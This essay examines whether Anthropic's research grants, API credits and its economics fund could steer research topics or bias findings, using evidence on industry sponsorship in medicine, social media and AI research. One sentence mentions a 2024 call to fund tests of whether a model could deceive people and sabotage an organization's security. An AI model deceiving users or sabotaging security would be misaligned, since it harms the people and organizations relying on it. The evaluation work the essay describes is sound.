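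Suppose a funder pays for 20 studies of whether AI reduces hiring. Economists find a reduction in 60% of studies that use payroll records and 20% of studies that use employer surveys. If the funder supports ten studies of each kind, about eight of the 20 will report a reduction. If it supports 15 survey studies and five payroll studies, about six will. The economists are honest in both cases, but readers who don't know which proposals the funder rejected can't see why the number changed.

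A company may also support the same people repeatedly. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked at 1,210 researchers who had published social media studies in leading journals. A tenth of them accounted for 79% of the companies' support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Anthropic's economics fund makes no direct grants below $1 million, so by design it will have few recipients, and each choice will have a large effect on what the fund produces.

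There are good reasons to let Anthropic's staff choose. They know what Claude can do, and few outsiders could judge both a biology project's merit and its potential to help someone build a weapon. The symposium speakers Anthropic named in 2025 were a varied group, although Anthropic later publicized tax ideas from economists including Anton Korinek, and it notes that he sits on its Economic Advisory Council.

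However, speaking invitations differ from research grants, and without a list of grantees nobody can check whether the grantees were equally varied. The University of Toronto arrangement is better evidence against the charge, because the university picks the winners.

### The tools

Anthropic has been open about what it hopes to gain when scientists use its products. It wrote in an announcement that its partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute would "position Claude at the center of scientific experimentation". In *Anthropic launches Claude for Life Sciences to speed up drug discovery*, Çelebi (2025) reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology, wants "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life sciences work to run on Claude.

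Credits also affect what researchers can compare. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can't show whether a competitor's drug works better. Similarly, a team with only Claude credits can compare Claude with unaided doctors or an older version of Claude, but it needs other funding to find out whether Google's Gemini would have matched more patients to the right disease.

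API credits help some research methods much more than others. *Studying People to Study AI* says a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. API credits worth $50,000 could cover the computing for 50 of the cheaper papers, but they couldn't be used to pay study participants. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which concerns research on language and AI, warns that universities become vulnerable when their work depends on companies' data and computing power.

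The science tests in the 2024 call raise a related concern. If a developer knows which of Anthropic's "tens of thousands" of new questions its model gets wrong, it knows what to improve next. The specialists who wrote those questions would be helping to develop a product as well as measure it. Rival developers could use the questions the same way, but only if they got a copy.

Without free credits, many recipients would probably have received no support. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, so it can help more laboratories than if it gave the same amounts in cash. Grantees also keep their data and can reuse much of their code with another model. That makes dependence on Claude less worrying, but it doesn't help a team that needs to compare Claude with other models now. Anthropic could solve this by adding $5,000 in cash for other companies' models whenever a project measures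 how well AI performs.

### The terms

None of Anthropic's announcements or program pages mention a right to stop or change a paper before publication, which would give the company the most control over research. Several of its terms encourage researchers to share results, such as the six-month deadline for the 2025 economists and the new fund's preference for early public reports.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Its economists design and analyze the study independently, but they must coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which OpenAI says is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Some review is reasonable because they work with confidential data on how people use OpenAI's products. But a disagreement about context could easily become one about how to present bad news. Anthropic had less need to check papers by the economists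 it funded in 2025, because they could use its Economic Index, which is already public.

Anthropic's individual grant contracts aren't public, and some could contain an approval clause. A contract for a weapons test is the most likely to have one, since somebody should check for dangerous details before publication. If Anthropic bought a finished test outright, it might also decide who else could use it.

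The publicity rights and interviews in the AI for Science rules give Anthropic more influence over how the public hears about the results. If ten projects out of 100 succeed and Anthropic's website features only those ten, readers may overestimate the success rate even though every story is true.

### Requests that could hurt Anthropic

Some of the research Anthropic requested is hard to explain as simple self-interest. In 2024 it offered to pay for tests of whether a model could deceive people and sabotage an organization's security, although a bad result could delay its own products. In 2026 it invited rare disease researchers to test where AI models fail.

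Anthropic would also pay for studies of taxes it might owe. It says in the EPF that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". In the fund's agenda, it asks for comparisons of taxes on profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, and notes the lack of evidence on who would bear the cost. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year. A 1% levy on that would raise $680 million a year, more than three times the whole fund.

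A company that cared only about its profits would have little reason to pay for the evidence that legislators need to design the tax. That is true even if Anthropic would pass some of the tax on to its customers, its competitors would pay too, and a modest tax would be better for the company than a law limiting how fast employers can replace workers.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares technology companies' influence on AI research with tobacco companies' influence on health research. It argues that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in polluting the evidence so that it can deny risks and delay action. Anthropic's 2024 call doesn't fit that comparison well, because it asked outsiders to look for serious dangers in AI models, including its own.

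Lin's report on the call raised a different possibility, that talk of catastrophe distracts from more pressing problems. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give Coca-Cola as an example of a company that used research as a distraction, by funding extensive work on the link between obesity and a lack of exercise. That work focused on a cause of obesity other than soda. Research on catastrophic AI is still about harm from AI, so if Anthropic's weapons tests distract anyone, they draw attention from one harm that its products might cause to another.

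So far, though, the tax studies are only a request.

### What sponsorship does in other fields

The best evidence that company money is associated with favorable findings comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

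Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 out of 100 independent studies had favorable results, about 76 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers covered whether sponsorship affected reports of harm, too few to give a useful answer.

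The reviewers could not explain the difference by the usual flaws in method. Company-sponsored studies were about as good as other studies at randomizing and following up patients, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The bias may therefore come from choices that the standard checks miss, such as a weak comparison drug or a generous summary of an ordinary result.

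A second funder may reduce bias toward the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Another possible explanation for the difference is that companies are most willing to fund a trial alone when they already expect the drug to succeed.

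Company money doesn't always go with larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, and found larger benefits in the studies without company sponsors. Even so, 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 studies without company sponsors. A company can lose a lot of money if an overly optimistic animal study leads it to pay for human trials, and Anthropic has a similar interest in accurate weapons tests.

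The medical figures apply only partly to Anthropic's grants. In 80% of the 409 highly cited trials, at least one author had an industry affiliation, whereas an AI for Science grantee chooses the question, does the research and writes the paper, so Anthropic has fewer opportunities to influence the result. The comparison with drug trials is most apt when a grantee measures how well Claude performs, since the study then tests the funder's product. A geneticist who uses Claude to find a promising drug and then tests the drug in cells has much less scope to make Claude look good. Economists who study AI and jobs fall somewhere in between. They aren't testing a product, but their conclusions could affect how governments treat the whole industry.

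#### Evidence on topics

Research on sponsors' influence over topics is more relevant to Anthropic, because a grant that sets a topic can steer a field without changing any results. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, one study of projects sponsored by the food industry found that 40% focused on physical inactivity as a cause of poor health and 10% on highly processed food. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes internal documents from 1959 to 1971 which show that the sugar industry diverted attention from eating less sugar by funding work on a tooth decay vaccine, though a vaccine would have been useful. *The Science for Profit Model* explains that sound research can still be "safe" for its sponsor because of what it focuses on.

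Such examples don't show how common the problem is. *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* cites a review of 36 studies on how sponsors influence medical research agendas. Only seven analyzed companies' internal records, where a deliberate strategy would be easiest to see. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that experts disagree about whether ties to industry have significantly skewed academic research.

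*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), the most thorough recent study of company funding in AI research, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It identified funders mainly from the acknowledgments. Companies funded 11% of the papers in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no recorded funding. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

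Gnewuch and Ruas's study suggests that company-funded papers have an outsized effect on what other AI researchers read, so a funder's choice of topics could influence people who never took its money. But companies may choose researchers whose work already attracts notice, and the study's data end before Anthropic's programs began. The study also didn't test whether the funded papers' findings favored the companies, which citations can't show.

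Social media research offers a closer parallel, because companies in that field also fund people who study the effects of their products. Of the 295 articles that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, 49% had an author with recent ties to a social media company, but only 20% of the articles gave any sign of such a tie. Company ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, which often focuses on users, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't determine whether the companies changed what these scientists studied or picked scientists already interested in users.

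### What the evidence supports

Anthropic's funding probably steers researchers' attention, since its calls for proposals match its plans and omit some awkward subjects. How much is unclear, because some laboratories might have studied the same disease anyway with another company's model. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare what applicants published before and after they applied, and compare the winners with applicants whom Anthropic narrowly rejected. Interviews wouldn't be enough because researchers may not notice outside influences on their own agendas, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out.

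There isn't enough evidence to say whether the money biases findings. If 60% of independent studies reported good news about AI, and funding raised that to 76%, as in the Cochrane example, researchers would need about 130 funded studies and 130 similar independent ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI for Science has supported enough projects to make this comparison possible. The economics fund is too small because its $200 million will pay for at most about 40 projects of the size Anthropic prefers.

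Anthropic could make the comparison much more convincing by using a lottery to choose among proposals that its reviewers rate equally. The winners and losers would then be alike on average, apart from the funding. Anthropic would also have to name the grantees, because outsiders can't rely on researchers to disclose who paid them. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors who had received company funding, only 14% of the funded years appeared in the editors' papers or in public lists of awards.

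Anthropic had obvious reasons to want goodwill when it announced the $200 million fund in June 2026. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they were moving toward selling shares to the public. Huamani reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies. A large research pledge can help a company that is about to face investors and legislators. But the timing shows only that Anthropic had a motive, and the pledge may not have changed anyone's opinion.

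An experiment could test part of this cheaply. Researchers could tell half of a random sample of voters about the fund, then ask the whole sample how much they trust Anthropic. It would be harder to learn whether grantees become gentler critics, because researchers would have to compare what grantees say about AI regulation before and after the award with what rejected applicants say over the same period.
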